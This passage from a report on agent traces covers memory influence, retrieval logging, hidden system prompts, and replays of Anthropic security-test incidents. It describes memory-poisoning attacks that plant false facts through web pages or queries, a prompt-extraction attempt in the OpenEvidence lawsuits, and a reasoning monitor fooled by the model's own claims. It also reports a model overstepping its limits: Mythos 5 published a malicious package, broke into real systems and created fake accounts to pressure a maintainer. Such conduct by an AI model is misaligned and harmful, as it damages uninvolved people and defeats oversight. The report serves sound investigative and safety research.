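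The agent also sometimes acted on an entry well after receiving it. For 52% of the entries it acted on, it first did so at least one step after receiving them, and for 11%, at least five steps after. An investigator who checks only the text that arrived just before an odd action could miss its cause.

Whether a run succeeded was a poor guide to whether memory had helped. The agent still failed in 89 of the 383 runs in which a memory entry helped, and still succeeded in 5 of the 16 in which one did harm. In one of those 5, TencentDB supplied a procedure for a different bug in Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. The agent spent steps 2 to 5 in the wrong part of the code, ruled it out at step 7, and fixed the real problem at step 9. Without the text of that procedure in the trace, the detour would look like the model's own mistake.

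The presence of memory in a run also does not show that memory affected the result. In 71 runs with memory, the agent solved a task that it had failed all four times without memory, but the judge found a helpful entry in only 6 of those runs. In another 87 runs with memory, the agent failed a task that it had always solved without it, and only 1 contained a harmful entry. Most of these changes were probably ordinary variation between runs.

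### How far to trust the results

MemUse is observational. It did not repeat each run with one entry removed, so "helped" means that the judge found evidence of a benefit in the record, and the agent might have done the same thing without the entry. The comparison with memory-free runs tests how a whole memory system affects success, but not how any one entry does.

The method probably misses diffuse effects. The judge counts general advice as an influence only if something in the action links it specifically to the entry. TencentDB's block of working principles was relevant in all 1,996 runs that received it, but the judge found that the agent acted on it in only 9. Such principles could make an agent more cautious throughout a run without leaving a specific link. The similar success rates make a large effect on task completion unlikely, but they don't rule out changes in how the agent worked.

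Xu and colleagues also did not measure how often the judge agrees with people. They gave the judge the correct solution to each task, which could inform its ratings of relevance and accuracy. Investigators of real incidents usually do not have a correct solution. MemUse can work without one, but these results do not show how well.

MemGovern had a further advantage because some of its cards came from earlier discussions of problems in the benchmark. Three such cards accounted for 7 of its 84 helpful entries, and nobody has measured the overlap across the whole collection. The overlap affects the measured usefulness of memory more than it affects the case for recording at the API, which depends on where the text enters.

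### Planted memories

MemUse could also link many entries to the tasks that produced them. All 194 helpful Mem0 entries came from tasks in the same sequence, typically 40 to 53 tasks earlier. When memory causes a problem, the explanation may likewise be in the record of a much earlier session.

Attackers can exploit this delay. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. A hidden paragraph on the page names a fake company as the official emergency booking provider, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later the user's flight is canceled, and the assistant recommends the fake company.

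A complete record of the later session would show the false entry in the input, but not the web page it came from. An investigator would need the transcript of the earlier session to find the page, and that transcript may no longer exist. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default but keeps memory files until the user or Claude removes them, so a false entry can outlast the evidence of its source.

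Attackers can also plant false memories without a web page or any access to the agent's memory store, by sending the agent ordinary queries. Researchers did this in an attack called MINJA. TechRadar reports that they got the false record stored more than 95% of the time and misled the agent more than 70% of the time. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, all now old, and later researchers noted that the conditions were idealized. The figures show that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed against a current product.

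Codex has an optional setting that keeps conversations involving web searches or outside tools from generating memories. This would block the travel attack, but Codex would also lose useful lessons from those sessions. Forcepoint instead proposes storing each memory with its source, a risk score, and whether the user confirmed it. If the source included the page's address, an investigator could still trace the fake booking company to that page after the original transcript was gone.

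## What is lost when a trace stores only a document's identifier?

Agents also receive text from searches of documents and memory stores, and a trace may record such a search only as a list of identifiers and scores. A reader can use an identifier to look up the text, but the text may have changed since the model received it.

### From document to passage

Search systems usually give a model parts of documents, not whole ones. OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes a typical process, in which OpenAI splits files added to a vector store (a searchable collection) into passages. By default, each passage is 800 tokens long and overlaps the previous one by 400. A 2,000-token refund policy would become four passages, and most of its sentences would appear in two of them.

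OpenAI then computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, for each passage. A search compares the query's embedding with each passage's embedding and ranks the passages by score. It can find relevant text that shares no words with the query. In OpenAI's example, the best match for "When did we go to the moon?" is a sentence about the first lunar landing.

By default, a search returns at most 10 passages. The developer can raise the limit to 50, set a minimum score, or have OpenAI rewrite the query first. The developer's program then formats the passages as text and puts them in the model's input with the question.

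OpenAI also offers a hosted file search tool, which runs all these steps on OpenAI's servers when the model decides to search. The request body then contains the tool's name and the vector store's ID, but none of the passages.

### What an identifier and a score leave out

Suppose the trace of a search contains only "refund-policy, 0.91". A reader can't tell which of the document's four passages the model received. If one passage gives the refund limit and another gives an exception for business customers, the model may have received the limit without the exception. A reader who opens the whole document will find both and may think the model ignored the exception.

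The entry also lacks a version. If a team replaces a policy with a new file of the same name, the filename leads to the new text. Developers who use OpenAI's vector stores can include a version number among the up to 16 attributes allowed for each file, but they have to add it themselves. Deleted files cause a similar problem. OpenAI warns that searches may still return text from a file for a short period after a developer removes it, so an agent could quote a deleted document.

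A list of scores does not show the order of the passages in the input, because a program can rearrange them after the search or cut them to fit a limit. OGX's *Vector Stores Configuration*, the documentation for a server that imitates OpenAI's API, gives a default limit of 4,000 tokens of retrieved text. Ten passages of 800 tokens would be twice that. By default, OGX also fetches five times as many candidates as the developer asked for, so a record taken before the final selection could list documents that the model never received.

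A trace that stores only an identifier also omits the wording around the passage. A program might introduce the same text as "current policy" or as "search results, possibly outdated", and a model could reasonably trust the first more. One developer, for example, complained that OpenAI's file search described documents as uploaded by the user.

### What current tools record

OpenAI's file search does not return the passages it retrieves unless developers request them with the `include` parameter. In the sample response in OpenAI's *File search*, the field for search results is empty, and the answer's four citations all give the same file ID and filename without identifying a passage. OpenAI's *Input Items*, part of its API reference, lists the results and sources of web searches as optional in the same way.

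The `include` parameter did not work everywhere. In a 2026 forum post titled *Evals API*, a developer describes testing file search with OpenAI's evaluation service, which rejected the parameter as unknown. For every search, the saved results showed "File search results:" followed by nothing, whether or not the search had found anything. The developer could only guess from the token counts that inputs of about 10,000 tokens probably contained passages and those of about 3,000 probably did not. When an answer was wrong, the developer couldn't tell whether the search had missed the right passage or the model had failed to use it.

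According to Aleph Alpha's *File Search*, the company's tool, unlike some others, returns the search together with its results, and each citation in the answer points to a particular passage.

OpenTelemetry sets a minimum of an identifier and a score for each document, but only if an operator chooses to record documents. The query text is also opt-in, so a default span may show which collection the agent searched but not its query or the documents it retrieved.

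Phoenix, the trace viewer mentioned earlier, uses a format that can store more than an identifier. *RETRIEVER Spans* (2026), a reference page for that format, lists fields for the query and for each document's identifier, text, score and metadata. The format numbers the documents in the order the search returned them. It has no separate field for a version, though a developer could put one in the metadata. Only the field that marks the span as a retrieval step is mandatory, so a valid span can still lack the documents' text.

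Even a full Phoenix span records only what the search returned. If the program later shortens the passages or drops some, the span will contain text that the model did not receive. A reader can check what the model received in the input messages of the next model call, if the trace has them.

### The refund limit that changed

On Monday, a customer asks a support agent about a refund. The harness searches the company's policies and gives the model a passage that lets staff approve refunds of up to $500. The agent quotes that limit, but the trace stores only the policy page's identifier and a score. On Tuesday, someone lowers the limit to $300. On Friday, an auditor uses the identifier to open the page, sees the $300 limit, and wrongly concludes that the agent invented the $500 figure.

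A content hash, a digest like those in MemUse's placement proofs, would have prevented this mistake, because changing even one character of a text changes its hash. If the harness had stored a hash of the passage when it added the passage to the input, the auditor could have hashed the current passage, seen that the two hashes didn't match, and concluded that the current passage is not the text the agent received.

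The hash does not contain the old wording, but the auditor can use it to test a guess. If changing 300 to 500 in the current passage produces the stored hash, the model received the $500 version. If anything else in the passage has changed, the auditor needs an earlier version of the page or a stored copy of the passage. A stored copy is simplest, because it shows the $500 limit and the auditor can check it against the hash in the trace to confirm that nobody has altered it.

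The hash would also help if the agent really had made a mistake. If the stored hash matched the current $300 passage, the auditor would know the $500 did not come from it. The agent might have invented the figure or taken it from another passage or a memory entry.

The harness should hash each passage as delivered, because a hash of the whole file would change if someone corrected a typo in an unrelated paragraph. But passage hashes can also change when the policy's wording has not, because a new paragraph at the top of the page shifts the boundaries of the passages below it. A mismatch therefore shows that the text changed, but not whether the change matters, which is another reason to keep a copy.

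### Prompts stored on a server

Instructions can be hard to recover for the same reason. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Enhanced Prompt Management* introduced prompts that developers could store on OpenAI's servers and call by ID. A stored prompt combined messages, tool definitions and model settings. The developer's program sent the ID and a few values, such as a customer's name, and OpenAI inserted the values into the stored text. The request body would contain the customer's name but not the instructions.

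A program could also specify a version of the prompt, but OpenAI's launch example did not. When no version was specified, the API used the latest one, according to Tessl's company blog post *OpenAI makes GPT prompts first class API citizens*. Two identical requests on different days could therefore give the model different instructions.

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it was retiring stored prompts, and its *Deprecations* page gave 30 November as the shutdown date. OpenAI now advises developers to keep prompts in their own code, where version control records each change. Prompt IDs in old traces may no longer lead to any text.

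This had already happened to users of an older OpenAI product, the Assistants API, which stored an assistant's instructions under an ID. OpenAI shut it down on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice. The next day a developer posted *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026) on OpenAI's forum. The developer still had the ID of a company help bot and could read its document collection, but every request for its instructions returned a "not found" error. A former colleague had written the instructions in OpenAI's dashboard years before, and nobody had kept a copy.

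Another developer in the thread had lost instructions in the same way, but recovered them from traces in Langfuse, a monitoring product. Those traces still contained the text itself after OpenAI had deleted the original.

### Produced but not seen

Even if a document has not changed, its presence in a run does not show that the agent read it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. Agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by writing input files and running the simulator, which produced reports of up to 846,800 characters.

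The main comparison was between two ways of delivering the report. In the "inline" condition, the harness pasted up to 100,000 characters of the report into the tool result. In the other, it saved the report to a file and gave the agent a table of contents, and the agent could choose which parts to open.

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues reran all 11,007 simulator calls to reconstruct everything the agents' simulations had produced. They compared this with the simulator output in the tool results each agent had received. For the 137 questions with numeric answers, they could then determine whether an agent's simulations had produced the correct value, whether the agent had received it, and whether the agent had chosen the right answer.

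| Model | Delivery | Value produced | Seen, if produced | Answer correct, if seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Inline | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Table of contents | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Inline | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Inline | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Table of contents | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
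| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Table of contents | 86.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% |

When GPT-5.1 was given the table of contents, it never saw the correct value in about 15% of the runs in which its own simulations had produced it. With the report inline, the figure was 1.4%. The three GPT models opened no part of the report in 42% to 60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Agents that skipped the report often read a second file they had told the simulator to write, which gave the same values with more digits. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, truncated the value instead of rounding it, and chose 2.750. GPT-5.2 lost more accuracy to errors made after seeing the correct value than to failures to see it. The exact form of the text therefore mattered, as well as whether the agent had received it.

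To isolate the effect of how the report was delivered, Zhang and colleagues froze 131 of GPT-5.2's runs, each after its first successful simulation. They continued each run three times with the report inline and three times with the table of contents. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report inline and 61.8% with the table of contents. The researchers used hashes to confirm that both versions had the same files, so a list of those files, even with their hashes, could not have explained the difference.

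A log entry for opening a file can mislead too. If an agent opened a file of more than 20,000 characters without choosing a range of lines, the harness returned only the first and last 80 lines.

The study used one simulator and models that are no longer the newest, without explicit reasoning settings, so the percentages may not apply to a current agent that searches company policies. The automatic labels agreed with a manual reading in 52 of 58 runs. They can be wrong because a matching number can refer to a different quantity. Zhang and colleagues also found a simple remedy, which was to tell the GPT models to take the value from the report. The models then almost always opened it, and about 99% of their answers were correct when they had seen the right value.

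### The case for identifiers

Operators have good reason to store only identifiers, because copies of the text take up much more space. If each search returns ten 800-token passages, or roughly 32 KB of English text, a million searches would produce about 32 GB. Storing that would cost about $3 a day at OpenAI's rate for vector stores, which is $0.10 per gigabyte per day after the first free gigabyte, though a monitoring service may charge more. An operator can reduce the cost by storing each distinct passage once and putting only its hash in the traces. A collection of 100,000 800-token passages would then need about 320 MB, plus new copies when documents change.

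Confidentiality is a harder problem. A company may let many engineers read its traces but only its personnel department open a salary document. An engineer who finds the document's identifier in a trace still needs permission to open it, but a copy in the trace would bypass that check. OpenTelemetry makes content capture opt-in partly for this reason.

Copies also make deletion harder. A company that has to erase a customer's records can delete just the original if its traces contain only the identifier, but if they contain passages, it has to find and delete those too. Keeping only a hash reduces this problem but may not remove it, because someone who can guess the deleted text can use the hash to confirm the guess, just as the auditor confirmed the $500 limit. The risk is greatest for short, predictable passages, such as a form in which only the customer's name or an amount varies.

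## How does unrecorded context change behaviour and mislead those who read traces?

A gap in a trace matters mainly if the missing text affected the agent. Researchers can measure such an effect by running a model many times from the same point, changing one piece of text, and comparing its behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic did this with recordings of security tests in which its models had attacked real companies.

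### Replays that change one instruction

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers tests in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 spent most of the run trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It succeeded, and 15 outside systems installed the package.

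Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions. In some replays, the researchers inserted a user message reminding it to deal only with the systems named in its task. They kept the wording the same but varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the action.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
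| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder had a very large effect, but half of that effect was gone after two turns. This fits Bui's view that recent text has more influence, although the instructions in OPENDEV faded over 15 or more tool calls. Anthropic suspects that a model tends to carry on with what it is already doing, and saw the same pattern in two other incidents. An investigator would therefore need to know a reminder's position as well as its wording. Mythos 5 was in the middle of an attack, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary work.

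Anthropic also replayed a run in which an unreleased research model lost its target because the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model had searched the internet for the target and broken into the systems of unrelated companies. For the replays, Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task with a command, without penalty, if it believed the environment had failed. In every replay, it quit within four turns of finding that the target was gone. If a trace omitted the instructions, a reader could easily think the run that ended early came from a more cautious model.

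Some edits changed what the model wrote but not what it did. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, such as details from genuine security certificates. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead at about the same rate, roughly 45%. When Anthropic instead added a single blunt line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. It would have been hard to guess from the added text alone which edits would change the model's behavior.

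### Small changes to a system prompt

Anthropic has also measured the effect of one line in Claude Code's system prompt. On 16 April 2026, it added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic wanted to make the new Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy, and had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing.

After users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse, Anthropic looked for the cause by removing individual lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with one line of the prompt included, and the company withdrew that line on 20 April. Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so it may have done less damage alone.

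Anthropic released the line on the same day as Opus 4.7. Anyone who switched models that day got both a new model and a new instruction, and could easily have blamed the model. Testing Opus 4.7 through the API would not have reproduced the problem, because the line was only in Anthropic's own products.

Two earlier changes had also contributed to the complaints. Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in early March. Later that month it began clearing Claude's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and a bug made this happen again on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier decisions, and users noticed forgetfulness and odd tool choices. This change removed context rather than adding it, so any session file that kept the old reasoning contained more than the model received.

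Because the three changes reached different users on different dates, together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Only one of them was an added instruction, so an investigator who finds a suspicious line in a prompt still has to test whether it caused the problem.

An older test suggests that even the date in a system prompt can affect the length of a model's output. Willison quotes a developer who in 2023 sent GPT-4 Turbo the same coding request with two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December. The mean length of 477 completions was 4,298 with the May prompt. With the December prompt it was 4,086, about 5% shorter, and the developer calculated that a gap this large would almost never arise by chance.

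The test used one request and one model that is now old, and a shorter answer isn't necessarily a worse one. An effect this small would be impossible to see in a single trace. Still, the result means that a date the provider adds, as OpenAI has done for some models, could affect more than answers to questions about dates.

### "Proceed without asking"

In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco describes a week of growing frustration in July 2026 with Claude Code, which kept going in directions Milco had not approved. While Milco was trying to find out why, the agent produced a paragraph from its system prompt. According to this paragraph, Claude was working autonomously, the user was not watching and could not answer questions, and asking for permission would block the work. The instructions included "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking." Claude was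 to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope.

Suppose a user asks Claude Code why a login test is failing. The trace contains three file reads, a test run, edits to two files, a second test run and a message that the test now passes. The user never requested a change, so a reviewer whose trace lacks the system prompt would reasonably call the edits overreach, and might conclude that this model tends to do more than users ask.

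A reviewer who has the paragraph would probably conclude that the agent was following instructions. Anthropic had told the agent that a question such as "Shall I fix this?" would only delay the work. The edits are easy to undo, and a fix arguably follows from a question about a failing test. The reviewer could still dispute whether the fix follows, but that is a much narrower criticism. If the agent had deleted the test database without asking, the paragraph would count against it.

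The two readings also lead to different remedies. Someone who blames the model may replace it, while someone who has read the paragraph can try to override the instruction. Milco did this by adding a section to a global CLAUDE.md file, telling Claude that the user was watching and wanted to be consulted. But if a later record includes Milco's file and not Anthropic's paragraph, an agent that goes ahead without asking will seem to have broken a plain rule, when it had received two contradictory instructions.

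Milco did not compare runs with and without the paragraph, so it is unclear how much of the behavior the paragraph caused. Claude might be too eager even without it. Milco found the text in the Claude Code program file, but Claude Code adds it to requests only under conditions that Milco could not identify. On Milco's work account, Claude said it had no such section, which may have been true because Claude Code may not have added the paragraph there. A saved request body from each account would show whether the paragraph was included.

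### Separating the model from its instructions

Investigators of the 2026 security incidents also had to work out how much of the behavior came from the model and how much from what people had told it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributed the behavior mainly to the circumstances. The prompt said there was no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the hidden data. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment. On this view, Claude attacked real systems because its instructions implied that they were simulated.

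By September Anthropic had changed its mind about Mythos 5, concluding that the model could recognize evidence that systems were real but that its context had biased how it read that evidence. Researchers had shown separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

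That comparison does not isolate the model's own bias. The copies saw each result without any of the earlier context, so they presumably did not see the false statement about internet access either. The prompt and the model's earlier reasoning could both have contributed to the gap.

A second test helps to separate them. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the PyPI plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it later fell to almost zero. The false statement had been there from the start, so it can't by itself explain the decline. The figure also rose back to about 40% after the harness compacted the conversation for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated history had been influencing the model's answers. Replaying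 the run without the false statement would test its effect most directly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately rather than through a misconfiguration. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. An accidental internet connection cannot excuse these actions, though a security exercise may itself suggest that the targets are simulated.

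Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run with changed wording. They stopped it just before the model submitted the code, replaced the history with a compaction summary, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real. The model could then continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results.

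After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The first result is strong evidence about the model, because Mythos 5 kept attacking when it had all the facts it needed to stop. In the second, an explicit ban stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples. An investigator who had the tool calls but not the summary could not tell whether a model had ignored a ban or never received one. The researchers note that limits like this would usually be in the system prompt or a user message, so a ban there might work better.

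Järviniemi and colleagues also compared eight models on the same 100 simulated security challenges, each starting with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. Differences in instructions can't easily explain a gap that large. However, newer Claude models suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, which may account for some of their restraint, and GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated.

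Both investigations relied on detailed transcripts of the original runs. An operator whose trace lacks reminders would have to start each replay from an input the agent never received. If the replayed model then behaved differently, the operator might attribute the difference to chance or a model update when the cause was a missing reminder.

### Judges that take their rules from the prompt

Companies with thousands of traces a day cannot have people read them all, so some use language models as judges. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks whether agents followed their instructions. It takes the system prompt, tool definitions and message log from a trace. A language model turns the explicit instructions into a list of rules, and further model calls judge whether the agent broke them. AgentPex tells the first model not to infer unstated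 rules, and that model returns an empty list if it finds no rules of a given type.

Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 customer-service traces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect outcome score in 58 of them, but AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 of those 58. The researchers counted 723 violations across Claude's traces. In 449 of these, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its prompt forbade.

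Writing to a user while calling a tool was a violation only because the customer-service prompt prohibited it. Claude Code's short-lived length limit, by contrast, was written on the assumption that Claude would write text between tool calls. If a trace lacked the customer-service prompt, AgentPex would have no such rule to apply, and the agent's score would probably rise even though its behavior hadn't changed.

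A trace that omits an exception would make permitted actions look like violations. For example, if the trace includes a rule that expensive workflows need approval but not a later message giving standing consent, the judge will mark every launch as a violation. Someone might then retrain or restrict an agent that had followed its instructions.

The study's traces included the system prompt, so its results don't show how often either error would occur. When people checked 13 violations that AgentPex had flagged, they found no false positives. But they checked them against the same trace, so they would not have caught a mistake caused by text missing from it. One remedy would be to withhold judgment when the trace does not establish what the agent received, as MemUse does with unproven deliveries.

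### Reasoning as a clue

When a trace lacks an instruction, the model's visible reasoning sometimes mentions it. In one of the three samples in which Mythos 5 ignored the instruction not to attack, its reasoning discussed contradictions in the summary, so a reader without the summary would at least have learned that it contradicted itself. Models may also reveal hidden text when they explain an answer, as GPT-5 mini did when it attributed the wrong date to a system message. A quotation is especially useful if someone can check it, as Milco did with the program file.

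Reasoning that doesn't mention an instruction is weak evidence that the model never received one. Anthropic warns that models do not always put everything they are thinking into their reasoning. In AISI's replays, the models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Asking the model afterward is also unreliable, because its answer depends on how the question is presented. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

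Mentioning a piece of text also doesn't show that the text influenced the action. When Anthropic added the certificate details, Mythos 5 wrote much more often that its target might be real, but it was no less likely to go ahead.

Reasoning can lead a reader to the wrong explanation. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had repeated so often that its environment was simulated that the monitor treated the claim as true. Adding the prompt to the record would not have corrected this, because the prompt also described the environment as having no internet access. Someone had to check what the machine could actually reach to find the error.

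Most operators could not repeat these analyses. Järviniemi and colleagues had access to the full reasoning of every model they studied, whereas Claude Code users can rarely read their model's full reasoning.

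## Why is injected context kept hidden, and who must disclose it?

Harness makers and providers could show people much of the text they inject, because they wrote it or their software assembled it. Some of their reasons for withholding it only justify keeping it off a user's screen. Withholding it from an operator's logs needs a stronger reason, because the operator pays for the model and is accountable for what the agent does.

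### Length and convenience

The simplest reason for hiding injected context is its length. In the auth task, showing the whole input would have made the user's request and the closing summary hard to find among the file contents. OpenTelemetry makes content capture opt-in partly because the content is often large.

The length of injected text is a reason to keep it off the screen, but a weak reason to withhold it from operators. Software can fold long text away without discarding it, as Claude Code's /context command partly does. Length isn't a problem in a log, because nobody has to read the log until something goes wrong. Operators who still find the text too bulky can turn content capture off, but they have no such choice for text that a provider adds on its own servers.

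In 2024, OpenAI added a sentence stating the training cutoff to GPT-4o mini's input for convenience. In the thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a staff member wrote that the company normally wants developers to have "100% control over what the model sees", but also wants its products to "just work". A developer replied that the sentence could conflict with newer documents that an application had retrieved.

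Even if the added sentence helped most developers, that would justify adding it but not keeping it hidden. OpenAI can describe the sentence in its documentation without harming developers who never read it.

### Safety

Someone who wants malware from a model could use the exact wording of a safety instruction to work out how to get around it. Knowing what triggers the instruction might help even more. This risk can justify withholding the text from operators as well as users, because an API customer may be the person the safeguard is meant to stop.

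OpenAI's staff member cited a similar concern in the same thread. Developers had asked to write the opening words of the model's reply, and the staff member said OpenAI would not allow it because it got around some of the model's safety training. That was a reason to limit what developers can control rather than what they can read.

Anthropic's own practice counts against the broadest version of the argument for secrecy. In the app prompt it published for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to write code that someone may use maliciously, even if the user claims an educational purpose. Anthropic evidently does not think this rule stops working once people have read it. The case for secrecy is stronger for the triggers and wording of the reminders, which Anthropic does not publish.

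A provider could also tell the operator that it added a safety instruction but keep the wording private. An attacker might use this notice to work out what triggers the safeguard, but Anthropic already accepts some of this risk when it labels refusals by category in API responses.

Another compromise is to delay disclosure. The law firm Jenner & Block describes a June 2026 draft of US government contract terms that would let the government test a contractor's model with secret benchmarks. The government would have to reveal the benchmarks only if it cited biased output as grounds for acting against the contractor. A provider could similarly keep its safety text confidential until an incident made the wording relevant.

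### Commercial value and the OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system for medical professionals, made the commercial argument for secrecy in court. It called a system prompt "a proprietary and extremely valuable asset for any AI company", in a passage that JD Supra quotes.

OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025, alleging that Pathway's co-founder had tried to trick OpenEvidence's system into revealing its full prompt. One input contained a question about an antibiotic, followed by a request for the "pr0mpt", with a zero in place of the "o".

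Pathway (2025) argued in a court brief that OpenEvidence had not identified any trade secret. It also argued, according to JD Supra, that questioning a product through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering. The law firm Troutman (2025) asked whether a prompt can still be a trade secret if the model freely gives it out.

The courts never decided that question. OpenEvidence filed similar suits against Doximity and Veracity Health in June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that it dropped the Pathway suit after Doximity bought Pathway. It settled with Veracity soon afterward.

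According to *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026), OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim against Doximity and relied on claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. Doximity denied the allegations and countersued for defamation and false advertising. A judge let both sides' claims proceed in January 2026, and the companies settled that October while they were still exchanging evidence.

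A ruling for OpenEvidence would have had little bearing on operators' logs. OpenEvidence wrote the prompt itself and could record it at any time, so the dispute was about outsiders' access to it. A provider could make the same argument about text it hides from its customers, but it could also share that text under a confidentiality agreement. Some of the text, such as today's date or OpenAI's sentence about October 2023, has little obvious value to a competitor.

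### The case for disclosure

When Willison found that GPT-5 was receiving a hidden message through the API, he asked OpenAI to document it. "I want to know everything that is being fed into the model," he wrote. He said he would be much more comfortable with the message if he knew exactly what it contained, and he did not ask OpenAI to remove it.

In a since-deleted post, xAI employee Igor Babuschkin said the company did not protect the prompts of its chatbot, Grok, because it believed that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". Willison's *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"* preserves the post.

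Babuschkin was defending access to standing instructions, which a company can publish in a file. Taken literally, Willison's "everything" also includes text that a provider adds only to some requests, such as a safety instruction after a classifier's warning. A public file could list the possible wordings, but an operator would need a record of each call to know which ones the model received.

### What companies publish

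| Company | Published text | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Core prompts for Claude's apps, including past versions | Versions used with web search, some tool instructions, the wording of reminders |
| xAI | Prompt files for Grok | In July 2025, some text that was in live use |
| OpenAI | Codex's built-in instructions and some of its automatic prompts | The system message OpenAI's server adds, and each user's own settings |

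Anthropic publishes the prompts of its chat apps but not the full prompt of its coding agent, and OpenAI does roughly the reverse. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. But OpenAI does not seem to guard ChatGPT's prompts closely. When OpenAI introduced a study mode in July 2025, Willison asked ChatGPT for the mode's instructions in several ways and got the same text each time, which is fairly good evidence that the text was real.

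Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024 and marks the changes between versions in bold. Willison had Claude Code split it into files with a dated history so he could compare the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 line by line. Someone investigating an old conversation in the app could use the archive to find the core prompt for that model. The published text is a template, though, with a placeholder for the current date.

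Codex's repository contains the opening instructions and some reminders, including the continuation prompts for its goal command. The instructions for GPT-5.5 include a rule never to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant to the request. A user who wondered why Codex avoided these creatures could look up the rule, but the repository can't show which conditional prompts Codex inserted in that user's session.

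Published files can also fall behind the live product. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 on a line that had never appeared in its published prompts. Willison noted that xAI was updating the files by hand, and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically when it went live. A few days later, xAI posted the details of its next prompt changes.

### What US procurement rules require

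Neither US procurement policy nor the EU's AI Act expressly requires a provider to disclose the text it added in a particular run.

The US policy that mentions system prompts most directly is a White House memo on buying language models for federal agencies, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

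- an acceptable use policy
- summary documents about the model, system or data
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that break the government's principles

System prompts appear only in a list of further information that an agency may request if its planned use calls for it. The list includes prompts that guide how a model answers, particularly when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. An agency can also ask a reseller about system prompts and filters the reseller added to another company's model.

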